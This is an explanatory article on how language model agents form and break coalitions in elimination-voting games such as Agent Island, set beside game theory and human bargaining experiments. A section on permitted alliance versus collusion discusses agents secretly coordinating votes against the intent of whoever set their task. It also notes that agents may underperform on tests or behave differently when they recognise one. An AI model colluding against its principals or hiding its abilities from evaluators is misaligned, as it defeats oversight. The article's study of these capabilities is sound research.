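# Predicting which coalitions language model agents form under elimination voting

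## How elimination voting works and what counts as a coalition

In elimination voting, the members of a group vote repeatedly to remove one member, until only one or a few remain. On the television show *Survivor*, for example, contestants vote each other out, and those voted out then choose the winner. Since 2025 researchers have run such contests among language models. Which players will band together, against whom, and for how long is an old question in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. A player needs allies to survive today's vote but may have to vote against them later, because only one player can win.

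*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) includes excerpts from one such game. Seven language models started the game under random labels, and five remained by the third round: FDDZ, PXBB, QSZX, XTFR and ZJLW. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW voted against QSZX, QSZX voted against XTFR, and FDDZ voted against ZJLW. QSZX received three of the five votes and was eliminated.

Most of these votes were based on promises between agents. In the first round, XTFR and ZJLW had agreed in private not to vote for each other, and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. They renewed the no-vote promise in the third round, when XTFR also had a no-vote promise with PXBB. QSZX and FDDZ had kept a pact since the first round, but they voted for different targets.

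In this setting, an agent is a language model that takes its own turns, reading messages, writing messages and acting. A separate program, the game engine, keeps track of play and calls the model only when its player has to move. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 social games for language models, prints the text that its engine sends on each call. This text contains the player's name, the rules, the player's goal, any private information, the messages the player may see, the available actions and the reply format. The engine then extracts the action from the model's reply and applies the rules.

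The Exclusion game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) is a simple example of elimination voting. In each round, every agent must vote to remove one other agent and may not abstain. An agent is removed only if enough agents vote for the same target. Each agent's reply has three lines: a vote, a list of agents to contact and a message. Messages arrive only in the next round, so agents have to plan a coordinated vote a round ahead.

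A model retains nothing between calls, so a promise from round 1 can affect round 3 only if the engine sends back some record of it. In Agent Island, every player updates a written memory of the game after each elimination. In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), a game discussed below, each agent has a running file of suspicions, alliances, plans and past eliminations. An apparent betrayal may be the result of a missing record or a formatting error. SocialGym's engine treats an unreadable reply as no action, which in a vote means an abstention. The share of replies it could not use as written ranged from 0.6% for GPT-5-mini to 11.1% for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, though most of these replies came from a card-trading game.

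### The two main test games

Much of the evidence about agents comes from two games, Agent Island and the Elimination Game. The developer who publishes as lechmazur presents the second in *Elimination Game Benchmark*.

| | Agent Island | Elimination Game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Seven different models under random labels | Eight models, labelled P1 to P8 |
| Talk before each vote | Private talks, then a public pitch by each player | One public statement each (up to 80 words), then three private exchanges (up to 70, 50 and 30 words) |
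| Private partners | Each player in turn picks one other player | Players rank one another, then form pairs |
| Vote | Secret, with a written reason; most votes goes out | Secret, with a written reason; most votes goes out |
| Ties | Random draw | Statements and a new vote, then votes received over the whole game, then random draw |
| Eliminations before the final | Five | Six |
| Jury | The five eliminated players vote for one of two finalists | The six eliminated players vote out one of two finalists |
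| Basis of the ranking | Wins only | Finishing position |

The timing of private talks affects what a pact can include. In Agent Island, they come before the pitches. XTFR gave this as its reason for not naming a target in round 1, and instead offered ZJLW a rule for choosing one. In the Elimination Game, private talks come last, so a pair can agree on a target just before voting.

Tie-break rules also affect who is eliminated. In round 2 of the recorded game, six players voted and QSZX received three votes, but a player labelled HQKM was eliminated. HQKM must also have received three votes, so a random draw saved QSZX. Under the Elimination Game's rules, the players would have voted again. After a second tie, the player with more votes against them over the whole game would have been eliminated, so a player who attracts votes early is easier to remove later.

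Both games end with a jury of eliminated players, who choose between the finalists. Every ally a finalist has voted out therefore has a vote on whether that finalist wins. Murphy writes that aggressive play can help a player survive in the short run but risks alienating the jury.

Both games have had versions without private talk. Murphy's early 2026 funding proposal for *Agent Island* describes a simpler version in which five players only pitched and voted, and lechmazur also ran a version with only public statements. Players in those versions could still vote together, but they had to arrange it publicly, where the player they were targeting could see.

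### Coalitions, pacts and defection

A coalition is a set of players who coordinate their votes or actions, whether or not they have said so. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW fit this definition in round 3, although PXBB denied belonging to a voting bloc. According to PXBB, XTFR and PXBB had agreed that a player dwelling on who was allied with whom would be a warning sign. QSZX then gave that sign when it used its pitch to accuse the two of coordinating. ZJLW mentioned a "post-pitch sync" when explaining its vote.

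A pact is an explicit promise between players, such as not to vote against each other. Pacts and coalitions don't always match. QSZX reported that it and PXBB had agreed in that same round not to vote against each other, but PXBB voted against QSZX.

A winning coalition has enough votes to impose its choice however the others vote. Among *n* voters, that takes more than *n*/2 votes. This means four votes with six or seven voters, three with four or five, and two with three. A minimal winning coalition stops winning if any member leaves. XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW formed a minimal winning coalition. If FDDZ had joined them, the four would still have won, but any one of them could have left without changing the result. Five players can form ten trios, so a theory that predicts only "a minimal winning coalition" leaves ten candidates.

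Both games remove the player with the most votes, even without a majority, so a minority can decide who goes out. If ZJLW had voted for FDDZ, QSZX would still have gone out, with two votes against one each for XTFR, ZJLW and FDDZ. XTFR and PXBB would have decided the result with two of the five votes. They would not have been a winning coalition, though, because the other three could have combined against them. He et al. prevent this kind of minority removal in Dead Last, one of the SocialGym games, by requiring a strict majority.

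Defection means breaking a pact or voting against a member of one's own coalition. XTFR defected in round 5 by voting against ZJLW, its partner since round 1. Only PXBB, XTFR and ZJLW remained. XTFR had promised both of the others that it wouldn't vote against them, but the rules didn't let players abstain or vote against themselves. If both promises were still in force, XTFR had to break one.

Whether XTFR broke a pact is harder to determine, because its promises made exceptions for evasive or contradictory behavior. In its final speech, it described the vote against ZJLW as putting its standards above loyalty. With exceptions this broad, almost any vote can be defended as keeping a promise. Neither engine enforces promises, so the theory of self-enforcing coalitions is relevant to these games.

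Measures of betrayal also differ. Lechmazur's "buddy betrayal" measure counts votes against someone the voter has chatted with in private. FDDZ's vote in round 3 would qualify, since FDDZ had talked to ZJLW that round. But FDDZ had asked for protection and received no promise, so it did not defect under the definition used here.

Exclusion means removing a player, as happened to QSZX, or leaving a player with less than it would have had under no deal. The second form occurs when a majority divides money or points in a way that leaves someone outside it worse off.

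### Permitted alliance and collusion

All of this plotting was legitimate play. Murphy's funding proposal describes Agent Island as an environment "in which bad behavior is permitted", so an agent that forms a secret alliance there is playing the game as intended. Collusion, by contrast, is coordination between agents against the intention of whoever set their task or rules.

The same words can be acceptable play in a game and collusion in another setting. Suppose a company asks the same five agents to write reports and to vote out the author of the weakest one in each round. If XTFR and ZJLW privately agreed to spare each other, that would be collusion, because the company wanted their votes to reflect the quality of the reports. Their messages could still be almost identical to those in the game, where they had already promised to target the weakest pitch.

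Records of permitted alliances are therefore evidence about collusion, although the alliances themselves are not collusion. They show that agents can find a partner, word a promise, keep it through several secret ballots and explain the resulting vote as a judgment on merit. Agents would need the same abilities to collude. The records don't show whether agents would use those abilities where collusion was forbidden, so it is much safer to infer from the games what agents can do than what they will do at work. Murphy's proposal makes this distinction between capability and propensity. It also warns that tests can understate capability, because agents may not manipulate as well as they can even with full permission, and an agent that recognizes a test may change its behavior. A failure to coordinate in these games would thus be only mildly reassuring. The stakes are also low, since the models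 receive no explicit reward for winning.

Some of the literature uses "collusion" differently. Curvo uses a phrase from economics, "collusion with unverifiable information exchange", for private talks that the rules of The Traitors require. Under the definition above, those talks are permitted coordination.

### Chosen teams and assigned teams

In Agent Island and the Elimination Game, any player may ally with any other. Hidden-role games also have secret coordination and elimination votes, but their rules assign the teams. Curvo's version of The Traitors has ten agents, three of them traitors and seven "faithful". The traitors learn one another's identities at the start and share a private channel, while the faithful learn only how many traitors there are. Each night the traitors remove one of the faithful, and each day all surviving players debate and vote someone out. The traitors win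 once they equal or outnumber the faithful. Werewolf follows the same pattern. In SocialGym's six-player version, two werewolves face four villagers, one of whom can inspect other players' roles.

Hidden-role games show how well agents serve an alliance assigned to them. In Curvo's small trial, which ran ten games with each of three models, the traitors got a perfect score for voting as a bloc whichever model was playing. That score does not show which partners they would have chosen. Agents are not always loyal even to an assigned partner. In SocialGym, werewolves cast between 0% (GPT-5-mini) and 36% (Qwen3-1.7B) of their daytime votes against their own living partner. Hidden-role games are therefore weak evidence for predicting which alliances agents will form. They are more useful for testing detection methods, because the researcher knows from the start who belongs to the hidden team.

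### What a testable prediction names

A testable prediction is made before the votes and names the coalition's members, its target and the round in which someone defects. "The strong players will ally" is too vague to check, and "the alliance will break up in the end" is almost certain to come true in a game with one winner. For the recorded game, a testable prediction might have been that XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW would vote together in round 3, that their target would be QSZX, and that XTFR would turn on ZJLW in round 5. Any of these parts could have been wrong even if the others were right.

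Some of the parts are easier to meet by chance than others. If all five agents had voted at random in round 3, the chance that three named agents would all pick QSZX was (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The chance that XTFR would spare ZJLW was 3 in 4, even without an alliance. He and colleagues calculated similar rates for SocialGym's two elimination games, Survivor and Dead Last. A random vote spares a declared ally 73% of the time, but hits the target that a speaker has asked others to vote for only 25% of the time. Agreement on a target is therefore much better evidence of a coalition than a no-vote pact that has held. In round 5, XTFR had only two possible targets, so a coin toss would have predicted its vote correctly half the time.

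Membership is the hardest part to verify, since three agents can vote alike because they judged the same speech to be the weakest. Checking it requires both the votes and the private messages, and Agent Island's logs contain both. The players had less information. When FDDZ explained its round 3 vote, it counted ZJLW among those who had voted against QSZX in round 2, but ZJLW had voted against HQKM, who could not have been eliminated without that vote.

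## Majority deals and the players they leave out

In the recorded Agent Island game, three players voted out QSZX and kept their own places, so the whole loss fell on the player outside their majority. The simplest theory of such majorities uses points instead of survival. Three players, A, B and C, have 100 points to divide. Any two of them can impose a division on the third, and if no two agree, all three get nothing.

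### Why no deal is safe

Game theorists describe this situation with a characteristic function, written *v*. It gives, for each possible coalition, the total that its members can secure without help from anyone else:

- v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = 100
- v(ABC) = 100

The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could secure on its own. Any two players can secure all 100 points, so a division (a, b, c) in the core must satisfy a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100 and b + c ≥ 100. Adding these gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the players would need at least 150 points. They have 100, so the core is empty.

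Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 by majority vote, and A and B agree to take 50 each. C would get nothing, so C offers B 60 and keeps 40, which makes both better off. A now has nothing and offers C 50, which is more than C's 40, and keeps the other 50. B is then left out and offers A 55, keeping 45. The bidding can go on forever. An equal three-way split is also unstable, because any two players can drop the third and take 50 each. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, make the same point that when any group divides a fixed sum by majority, some majority will always object to the current proposal.

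Which divisions of the 100 points are in the core depends on the voting rule. If a division needs all three votes, no pair can secure anything alone, so every division is in the core. If it needs A's vote plus one other, only (100, 0, 0) is in the core, because A can make a deal with whichever of B and C accepts less, until both accept nothing.

Outcomes can still follow a pattern when the core is empty. Palfrey (2014) reviews committee experiments that began with Fiorina and Plott in 1978 in *Experiments in Political Economy*. Fiorina and Plott's five-member committees chose a point on a blackboard, and each member earned more the closer the point was to their own target. The choices clustered near the core when the targets produced one, and they still clustered in much the same way when the researchers moved one target slightly so that the core disappeared.

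Even when a core exists, a group may not choose it. Eavey and Miller gave three-person committees a short list of options that included a fair option outside the core, and eight of ten committees picked the fair one. They took this as evidence of concern for others. Salant and Goodstein later showed that the result is also consistent with people ignoring small differences in payoff.

### How large a coalition should be

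Even if no division is stable, theory may still predict how many players will join the winning side. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that only minimal winning coalitions form. This size principle assumes that the game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains others lose, and that players are rational, have perfect information and can pay one another. Under these conditions, a member the coalition doesn't need to win takes a share and adds nothing. If three of five players split 100 points equally, each gets about 33, and admitting a fourth would cut that to 25.

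In Riker's looser version for real politics, participants build coalitions as large as they *believe* they need, so a leader who doubts an ally's vote may want an extra member. This is realistic, but it makes the principle harder to refute, because doubt could explain almost any oversized coalition.

Elimination voting meets the premises only in part. It has a single winner, but players cannot transfer part of their survival to one another, and they can hide information in private talks. A fourth vote against QSZX would have left the other three voters no worse off that round. Players in elimination games therefore have less reason to keep a coalition small than people dividing money do.

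### The price of a partner

The size principle doesn't determine what share a player must be offered in return for their vote. Baron and Ferejohn's bargaining model (1989) does, by specifying who makes offers and what happens after a refusal. One of *n* players, where *n* is odd, is chosen at random to propose a division of a fixed sum. Everyone votes, and if a majority approves, the players receive their shares at once. Otherwise the sum is multiplied by a discount factor δ, and a proposer is again chosen at random. With δ = 1 the sum stays the same after a refusal, and with δ = 0.5 each refusal halves it.

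The solution takes four steps:

1. All players have the same chance of proposing, so before the draw each expects 1/n of the sum.
2. After a refusal, that expectation is worth δ/n. A player who is offered δ/n therefore gains nothing by refusing.
3. The proposer needs (n + 1)/2 votes. One is the proposer's own, which leaves (n − 1)/2 to buy.
4. The proposer pays δ/n to each of those partners, gives the rest nothing and keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

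For three players and δ = 1, the proposer keeps 1 − 2/6 = 2/3 and gives one partner 1/3. With 100 points, the division is about 67, 33 and 0. The partner accepts half of what the proposer gets, even though waiting would not shrink the total, because it could be left out of the next deal. If it refused, it would be equally likely to propose and keep 2/3, receive 1/3 again, or get nothing in the next round, which averages exactly 1/3.

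Baron and Ferejohn's solution assumes that players ignore the past. Palfrey explains that without this assumption the game has infinitely many equilibria, because proposers can favor or punish particular players for earlier offers and votes. With the assumption, a proposer has no reason to prefer one equal partner to another. Baron and Ferejohn therefore predict the size of the coalition and the share offered for a vote, but not which players the proposer will choose. That choice might depend on the favors and grudges that their solution leaves out.

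Where players differ, we can sometimes use the theory to predict which partner a proposer will choose, but the reasoning is easy to get wrong. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) gives an example in which Alice, Bob and Carol have up to three rounds to agree, and each has a default payoff if they fail. Suppose that Alice proposes first, Bob second and Carol last, and that Bob's default is higher than Alice's. In the last round Carol would win Alice's vote, because Alice would accept less than Bob, and Bob would get nothing. In the second round Bob would therefore also seek Alice's vote, leaving Carol with nothing. Since Carol would get nothing if the first offer failed, Alice can open by offering her zero and keeping everything. Carol is the weak partner even if her own default is large, which a proposer who looked only at the defaults could easily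 miss.

### What people do

Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, tested these predictions on groups of three people dividing $30. All three entered a proposal, a computer drew one, and the group voted on it, repeating the process until a proposal passed. The researchers reshuffled the groups after each game and paid participants for one of the ten games, chosen at random. Some people returned for another session, so the researchers reported results for novices and experienced players separately.

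Most proposals left someone out. Across the three versions in which the sum did not shrink, 69% of novices' proposals and 85% of experienced players' proposals were for minimal winning coalitions. Proposers took more than their partners, but about half of the money instead of two thirds.

Proposers offered more than the theory predicts because they correctly judged how people would vote. Voters rejected at least 97% of offers below a third and accepted only about half of the offers of exactly a third, which in theory should be just enough. Frechette and colleagues calculated that, given how people voted, a proposer would earn the most on average by offering a partner between 45% and 50%, which is close to what proposers did offer.

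People's own share was the only consistent influence on how they voted. They were willing to join a deal that left another player out if their own share was large enough, and refused if it was small. Giving someone nothing made no clear difference, so voters were not protecting the player left out.

The pattern holds in other versions of the game. Fréchette and colleagues had five people divide $60. In *The Paradox of New Members*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007) had groups of three divide 120 points in at most 20 rounds.

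| Game | Proposer's predicted share | Proposer's actual share | Minimal winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, $30, constant sum | 67% | 51% novices, 52% experienced | 69% novices, 85% experienced |
| Three people, $30, sum halves after each refusal | 83% | 50% novices, 59% experienced | 43% novices, 77% experienced |
| Five people, $60, constant sum | 60% | 39% novices, 40% experienced | 77% novices, 94% experienced |
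| Three people, 120 points, constant sum | 67% | 52% | 65% of games |

The actual shares for the $60 and 120-point games cover only minimal coalitions. Proposers took less than the theory predicts in every row. Most coalitions were minimal, except among novices dividing a shrinking sum, and minimal coalitions became more common with experience.

People also learn to exclude other players as they repeat the game. Across the three voting arrangements that Drouvelis and colleagues tested, the share of groups forming minimal winning coalitions rose from 35% in the first game to 90% in the tenth, while the share splitting the money equally among everyone fell from 35% to 4%. A single game between beginners would therefore be a misleading guide to how practiced players divide the money.

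Tremewan and Vanberg (2018), in *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, put no structure on when players made offers and voted. Most of the three-person games still ended in minimal winning coalitions, but the proposer's advantage was reversed. Agents that approach one another in private before an elimination vote also have no official proposer, so the prediction about coalition size is safer to apply to them than the one about the proposer's reward.

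In *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, Merkel and Vanberg had participants earn the money in a quiz before dividing it. Under unanimity, participants agreed on divisions between an equal split and one proportional to what each had earned, and they largely did the same under majority rule. A majority that can exclude someone does not always do so, and a visible claim to the money seems to protect the person who has it.

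### Whether shares follow votes

In parliaments and some games, players hold different numbers of votes. The sociologist William Gamson proposed in 1961 that coalition partners divide the prize in proportion to the votes each contributes, and that players look for the winning coalition with the fewest total votes. Political scientists call the proportional division Gamson's law, and many studies of how governing parties divide ministries support it.

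Frechette and colleagues tested Gamson's law against Baron and Ferejohn's theory by giving two people 45 votes each and a third person 9. Any two could win together, so all three had the same real power. Under Gamson's law, a 45-vote player should always choose the 9-vote player as a partner and keep 45/54 of the total, or 83%, because a deal with the other large player would yield only half. Under Baron and Ferejohn's theory, the difference in votes shouldn't matter as long as everyone has the same chance of proposing.

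The number of votes a player held made very little difference. Novices with 45 votes asked for 53% of the money and those with 9 votes asked for 48%, but with experience they asked for 53% and 52%. Novices with 45 votes included the player with 9 votes in 64% of their proposals and the other player with 45 votes in 56%, a gap that could be due to chance. In the 120-point game of Drouvelis and colleagues, where any two players could win, the player with three votes earned 41 points on average and those with two votes earned 39.

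When Frechette and colleagues made the chance of proposing proportional to votes, large players chose the small player as a partner more often, as Baron and Ferejohn's theory predicts. A player with 9 of 99 votes proposes only one time in eleven, so to expect a third of the money overall, that player must be included in 90% of the large players' proposals. Experienced large players included the small player 77% of the time and each other 47% of the time.

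This result may also explain why Gamson's law looks so strong in parliaments. Large parties usually form the government, and whoever proposes takes more. When Frechette and colleagues simulated players who followed Baron and Ferejohn's theory exactly, with larger blocks proposing more often, the standard statistical test still showed shares rising with votes. A correlation between votes and rewards is therefore not enough to show that partners divide rewards in proportion to votes.

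An experiment by Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, illustrates the same risk. One strong player faced three weak players with four votes each, and the players agreed on a coalition and a binding division of the prize at the same time. When the strong player held seven votes, the weak partner in a two-player coalition got 34% of the prize on average. When the strong player held nine, the weak partner got 32%. Gamson's law gives 36% and 31%, so it came close on the shares, but it failed to predict the choice of partner. Under the law, the weak players should have preferred one another when the strong player held nine votes, since three equal partners would get 33% each. Instead, the share of coalitions that paired the strong player with one weak player rose from 86.4% to 94.5%.

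The number of ways a player can win matters more than how many votes the player has. Drouvelis and colleagues showed this with three people holding 3, 2 and 2 votes, where a proposal needed 5. Only the strong player could not be replaced, and the weaker players earned 25 points each. The researchers then added a fourth person with one vote, so the two weaker players could win without the strong one. Their earnings rose to 30 points each, although the new coalition formed in only 19 of 160 games, which suggests that a possible coalition can change the terms of a deal even when it never forms.

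But real power does not determine who joins whom. In another version of the $60 game, Fréchette and colleagues gave one person three votes and the other four one vote each. A one-vote proposer could win with the strong player alone or with the three other weak players. In theory, weak proposers should choose the strong player a quarter of the time. They chose the strong player in 70% of minimal coalitions as novices and 74% with experience, because they kept about half of the money that way and only a third in a coalition of four.

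### Language models bargaining in threes

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (November 2026) put language models in a similar position. Three representatives each had instructions to get the best payoff for their own group. One chose a plan from a fixed menu and put it to a single vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. The same model played all three roles, with a separate call for each action.

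The paper opens with a game in which a plan needed all three votes to pass. The second representative asked for plan P1, but the proposer offered P2.

| Points for each group | P1, the request | P2, the offer | P4, another compromise | P3, if the vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's group | 51 | 77 | 57 | 41 |
| Requesting party's group | 58 | 33 | 47 | 42 |
| Third party's group | 60 | 71 | 50 | 42 |
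| Groups better off than under P3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The requesting party voted no, since P2 would have cost its group nine points, and everyone received the fallback.

A game with a single offer and a fallback is simpler than Baron and Ferejohn's, and political scientists have a separate theory for it, which Palfrey also reviews. Under this theory, the proposer should choose the option that gives it the most among those that enough voters prefer to the fallback. Under majority rule that is P2, because the proposer and the third party both gain. Under unanimity it is P4, which gives the proposer 57, but the proposer offered P2 and ended up with 41 as a result.

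Ali first compared majority rule and unanimity using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted and exactly one plan on each menu would benefit everyone. Each game ran with and without the messages that accompanied earlier proposals, giving 24 votes under each rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and each excluded one group by leaving it with less than its fallback, although no group left the game. Under unanimity, two offers passed, and both benefited everyone.

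The majority results resemble those of an experiment by McKelvey, described by Palfrey, in which groups of three people chose from four fixed options. One option paid everyone the same, and the other three favored some people over others. The groups chose an unequal option more than 95% of the time. In both cases a fair plan was available, but the voting rule let a majority choose a different one.

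Requiring unanimity protected the weaker groups by blocking harmful offers, not by producing better ones. If Ali had required three votes for the offers made under majority rule, the votes cast would have blocked all 15 harmful deals. But in the games that did require three votes, proposers offered the plan that benefited everyone only twice in 24 attempts, and the other representatives never suggested it in their 24 counteroffers. The other 22 votes ended in the fallback.

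People also find agreement harder under unanimity, partly because individuals reject offers more often, as Miller and Vanberg found in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*. Under majority rule, someone who refuses an offer risks being left out of the next one, and unanimity removes that risk. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals also fail more often in larger groups under both rules.

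To find out why the models' offers failed, Ali ran a final experiment of 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Every game required unanimity and had four plans like those in the opening case. Two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received a count of how many groups would gain under each plan. Every offer then went to a new vote, and the voters never received these counts.

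With the reminder alone, 6 of the 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, compared with 31 with the counts. In 26 games, only the copy with the counts ended in such a deal, and in one game only the copy without them did. The increase of 41.7 percentage points (95% interval 18.8 to 58.5) is far too large to be chance.

### Votes that fit the theory and proposals that do not

The single-offer theory assumes that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. Qwen's votes fit this assumption. All 37 offers that would have benefited everyone passed, and the party that stood to lose rejected the other 83. People fit the theory less well and often turn down a third of the money when it predicts they will accept.

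This was an easy test, however, because each voter saw its own payoff beside the fallback and only had to compare the two numbers. Ali had also screened the candidate models for this ability. Qwen3-Next-80B cast all 12 of its trial votes correctly before the experiment began, and Ali excluded a smaller model that failed the overall screening. The compromises also offered more than token gains. In the opening case, P4 would have given the other two groups gains of five and eight points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would accept a gain of one point while the proposer took fifty.

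The proposals fit much less well. Only one plan on each four-plan menu made anyone lose points, and it was always the plan that gave the proposer the most, so all 83 rejected offers were for that plan. Without the counts, proposers chose it in 54 of 60 games. Random choice would have produced an offer that benefited everyone about half the time, so confusion alone does not explain their choices. They chose as if two votes were enough or the other votes did not matter.

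The proposers more likely failed to work out how the others would vote than forgot the rule, because both copies had the reminder. Ali has some evidence for this from GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 was given the histories of the 12 unanimous conflict games and asked for a new offer, it proposed the compromise once. It did so nine times when the prompt also included a count of the groups that gained, a repeat of the number of votes needed, and an instruction to assume that voters support gains and oppose losses. Nobody voted on these offers, so they show only a change in proposals.

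The counts may have worked more crudely, since a proposer could succeed by choosing any plan marked "3" without predicting the votes. Qwen's choices between the two compromises suggest that something like this happened. A proposer that predicted the votes and maximized its own group's gain would always have picked the compromise that gave that group more, such as P4. With the counts, Qwen picked that compromise 14 times and the requesting party's preferred plan 17 times. By the theory's standard, the counts raised the number of correct proposals from 2 to 14 out of 60, a smaller improvement than the rise in agreements suggests.

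People showed nearly the opposite pattern in the $30 experiment, where voters departed from the theory and proposers adjusted to them almost from the start. In Ali's games, the models voted as the theory predicts but did not adjust their proposals to those votes, even though the same model played both roles. Qwen rejected every losing offer as a voter but made 83 such offers as a proposer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because people played ten games and saw the results of each, while each copy of the proposer made a single offer. Still, it suggests that how an agent votes is a poor indicator of how well it predicts the votes of others.

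Proposing a target in an elimination game requires that foresight too, because an agent has to judge who will join a vote against whom without being shown how many players would benefit. The player in danger has no veto, so the majority results are the closer parallel. In a majority deal, two sides gain and a third loses, and the third can't stop the deal by objecting.

Ali's design limits how far the parallel holds. Each game had one model in all three seats, so the results cannot show whether agents prefer some models to others as partners. The menu was fixed, and in the Qwen games it also determined who would lose, because the proposer's favorite plan always harmed the party making the request. A proposer could not raise its offer to win a vote or choose between two possible partners, which are the main decisions in Baron and Ferejohn's game. The counts were tested in a real vote with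 only one model and only under unanimity. Each game ended with its vote, and the winning plan took effect automatically, so no agent had to trust a partner to keep a promise.

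## Which coalitions last when promises cannot be enforced

Unlike a deal in Ali's games, a coalition in elimination voting can break up after it wins, because a majority that has removed one player can later remove one of its own members. Before joining a coalition, a player has to consider how its members will treat one another once they have won.

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006, final version 2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin model which coalitions last when promises cannot be enforced. They had in mind political groups, such as juntas, whose members can push one another out. Their *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (2007) applies the model to societies whose institutions do not allow political commitments. Players in Agent Island and the Elimination Game are in a similar position, because they can vote one another out and cannot enforce promises.

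### Powers, removals and shares

Each player in the model has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. A subgroup wins within a group if it has more than a set fraction of the group's power, which is one half under majority rule.

A subgroup with more than half of the group's power can permanently remove everyone else. The same rule then applies among the survivors, counting only their power, until no winning subgroup wants to remove anyone else. The remaining players, called the ruling coalition, divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power.

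Players cannot bargain over these shares. A player with power 10 can't win over a player with power 1 by promising an equal split, because nothing would force the stronger player to keep the promise. A member's share therefore depends only on the coalition's total power. A player with power 3 gets 25% of the prize in a coalition with total power 12, but only 14% in one with total power 22. Each player prefers the coalition with the least total power among those that include them.

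A coalition is self-enforcing if no group of its members is both able and willing to remove the rest. A group is able if it has enough power to win. It is willing only if it would itself last, because otherwise some of its members would foresee their own removal and refuse to join.

A single player is a self-enforcing coalition because nobody else is left. Two players with unequal powers are not self-enforcing, because the stronger one has more than half of the power and can take the whole prize. Three players with powers 3, 4 and 5 are self-enforcing. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then take everything from the weaker. The player with power 3 therefore refuses to join the player with 4 against the player with 5. The other pairs fail for the same reason, so the trio lasts. Riker's size principle instead predicts a pair, since two players are enough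 to win.

### Finding the ruling coalition

Acemoglu and colleagues begin with four requirements. The ruling coalition must come from within the existing group, have enough power to win and be self-enforcing. Players must also not settle for one such coalition when the players it shares with another would do better in the other. Only one rule meets all four requirements, and it works up from small groups to large ones:

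1. Count every single player as self-enforcing.
2. For a larger group, list all the smaller subgroups that have enough power to win.
3. Cross out those that are not self-enforcing, which earlier rounds of the procedure have already settled.
4. Compare the remaining subgroups with the whole group, and choose the one with the least total power. If this is the whole group, the group is self-enforcing.

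Acemoglu and colleagues write γ(A) for the total power of coalition A, and M(X) for the set of smaller subgroups of X that are both winning and self-enforcing. The ruling coalition φ(X) is the member of M(X) ∪ {X} with the least total power.

The least powerful candidate coalition prevails because the players it shares with any other winning coalition prefer it. Each winning coalition has more than half of the power, so any two overlap. The players in both get a larger share in the one with less total power, and the other can't win without them.

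A bargaining game gives the same answer. A randomly chosen player proposes a coalition, and its proposed members vote. If the yes votes carry enough power, everyone outside the coalition leaves. If not, another player makes a proposal. Each round of removals very slightly reduces the survivors' payoffs. Without this reduction, the outcome could depend on the order of moves or on players who are certain to be removed. Some equilibria still involve plainly wasteful votes, so Acemoglu and colleagues use a stricter definition of equilibrium that rules them out.

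### Why the strongest player sometimes goes out

Two groups of four players show how much the lasting coalitions depend on the players' exact powers. In both, the strongest player has power 10 and can't win alone.

| Possible coalition | Powers 3, 4, 5 and 10 | Powers 2, 4, 7 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed to win | More than 11 | More than 11.5 |
| The strongest player and one other | Wins, but 10 then removes its partner | Wins, but 10 then removes its partner |
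| The three weakest players | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, wins and lasts | 2 + 4 + 7 = 13, wins, but 7 then outweighs 2 + 4 |
| All except the second strongest | Wins, but 10 outweighs 3 + 4 | Wins, but 10 outweighs 2 + 4 |
| All except the second weakest | Wins, but 10 outweighs 3 + 5 | Wins, but 10 outweighs 2 + 7 |
| The three strongest players | Wins, but 10 outweighs 4 + 5 | 4 + 7 + 10 = 21, wins and lasts |
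| Player removed | 10, the strongest | 2, the weakest |

In the group with powers 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest player could invite any two of the others into a coalition of three. They would refuse, because the strongest player would have more power than both of them together. The three weaker players can safely combine against the strongest, since no two of them would dare to drop the third.

When four players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weakest can't form a lasting coalition against the strongest, because the player with 7 would dominate the other two once the player with 10 was gone. The players with 4 and 7 together have slightly more power than the player with 10, so these three can form a lasting coalition. The player with 10 gets 48% of the prize in that coalition, but gets nothing when the three weakest players can vote it out.

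More power can therefore leave a player worse off, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that a strong player might want to give some up. If the player with power 10 in the first group could reduce its power to 4.5, it would become one of the three weakest players, alongside those with 3 and 4. These three would form a winning coalition that lasts, and the player who gave up power would receive 39% of the prize instead of nothing.

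A stricter voting rule can protect fewer players. Suppose that players with powers 3, 4 and 5 need more than 60% of the remaining power to remove anyone. The players with 4 and 5 together have 75%, so they can remove 3. After that, 5 has only 56% of the remaining power and can't remove 4, so the ruling coalition is the pair. Under simple majority rule, the stronger member of any pair could remove the weaker, so the ruling coalition would be all three players.

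Under majority rule with no ties, a self-enforcing coalition always stops being self-enforcing when it gains or loses one player. If a newcomer has less power than the existing members combined, they can remove the newcomer and return to their original coalition. If the newcomer has more, the newcomer can remove all of them. Losing a member has the same effect because, if the remaining players were self-enforcing, the original coalition would have been a self-enforcing group plus one player, and therefore unstable.

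### Nearly equal players

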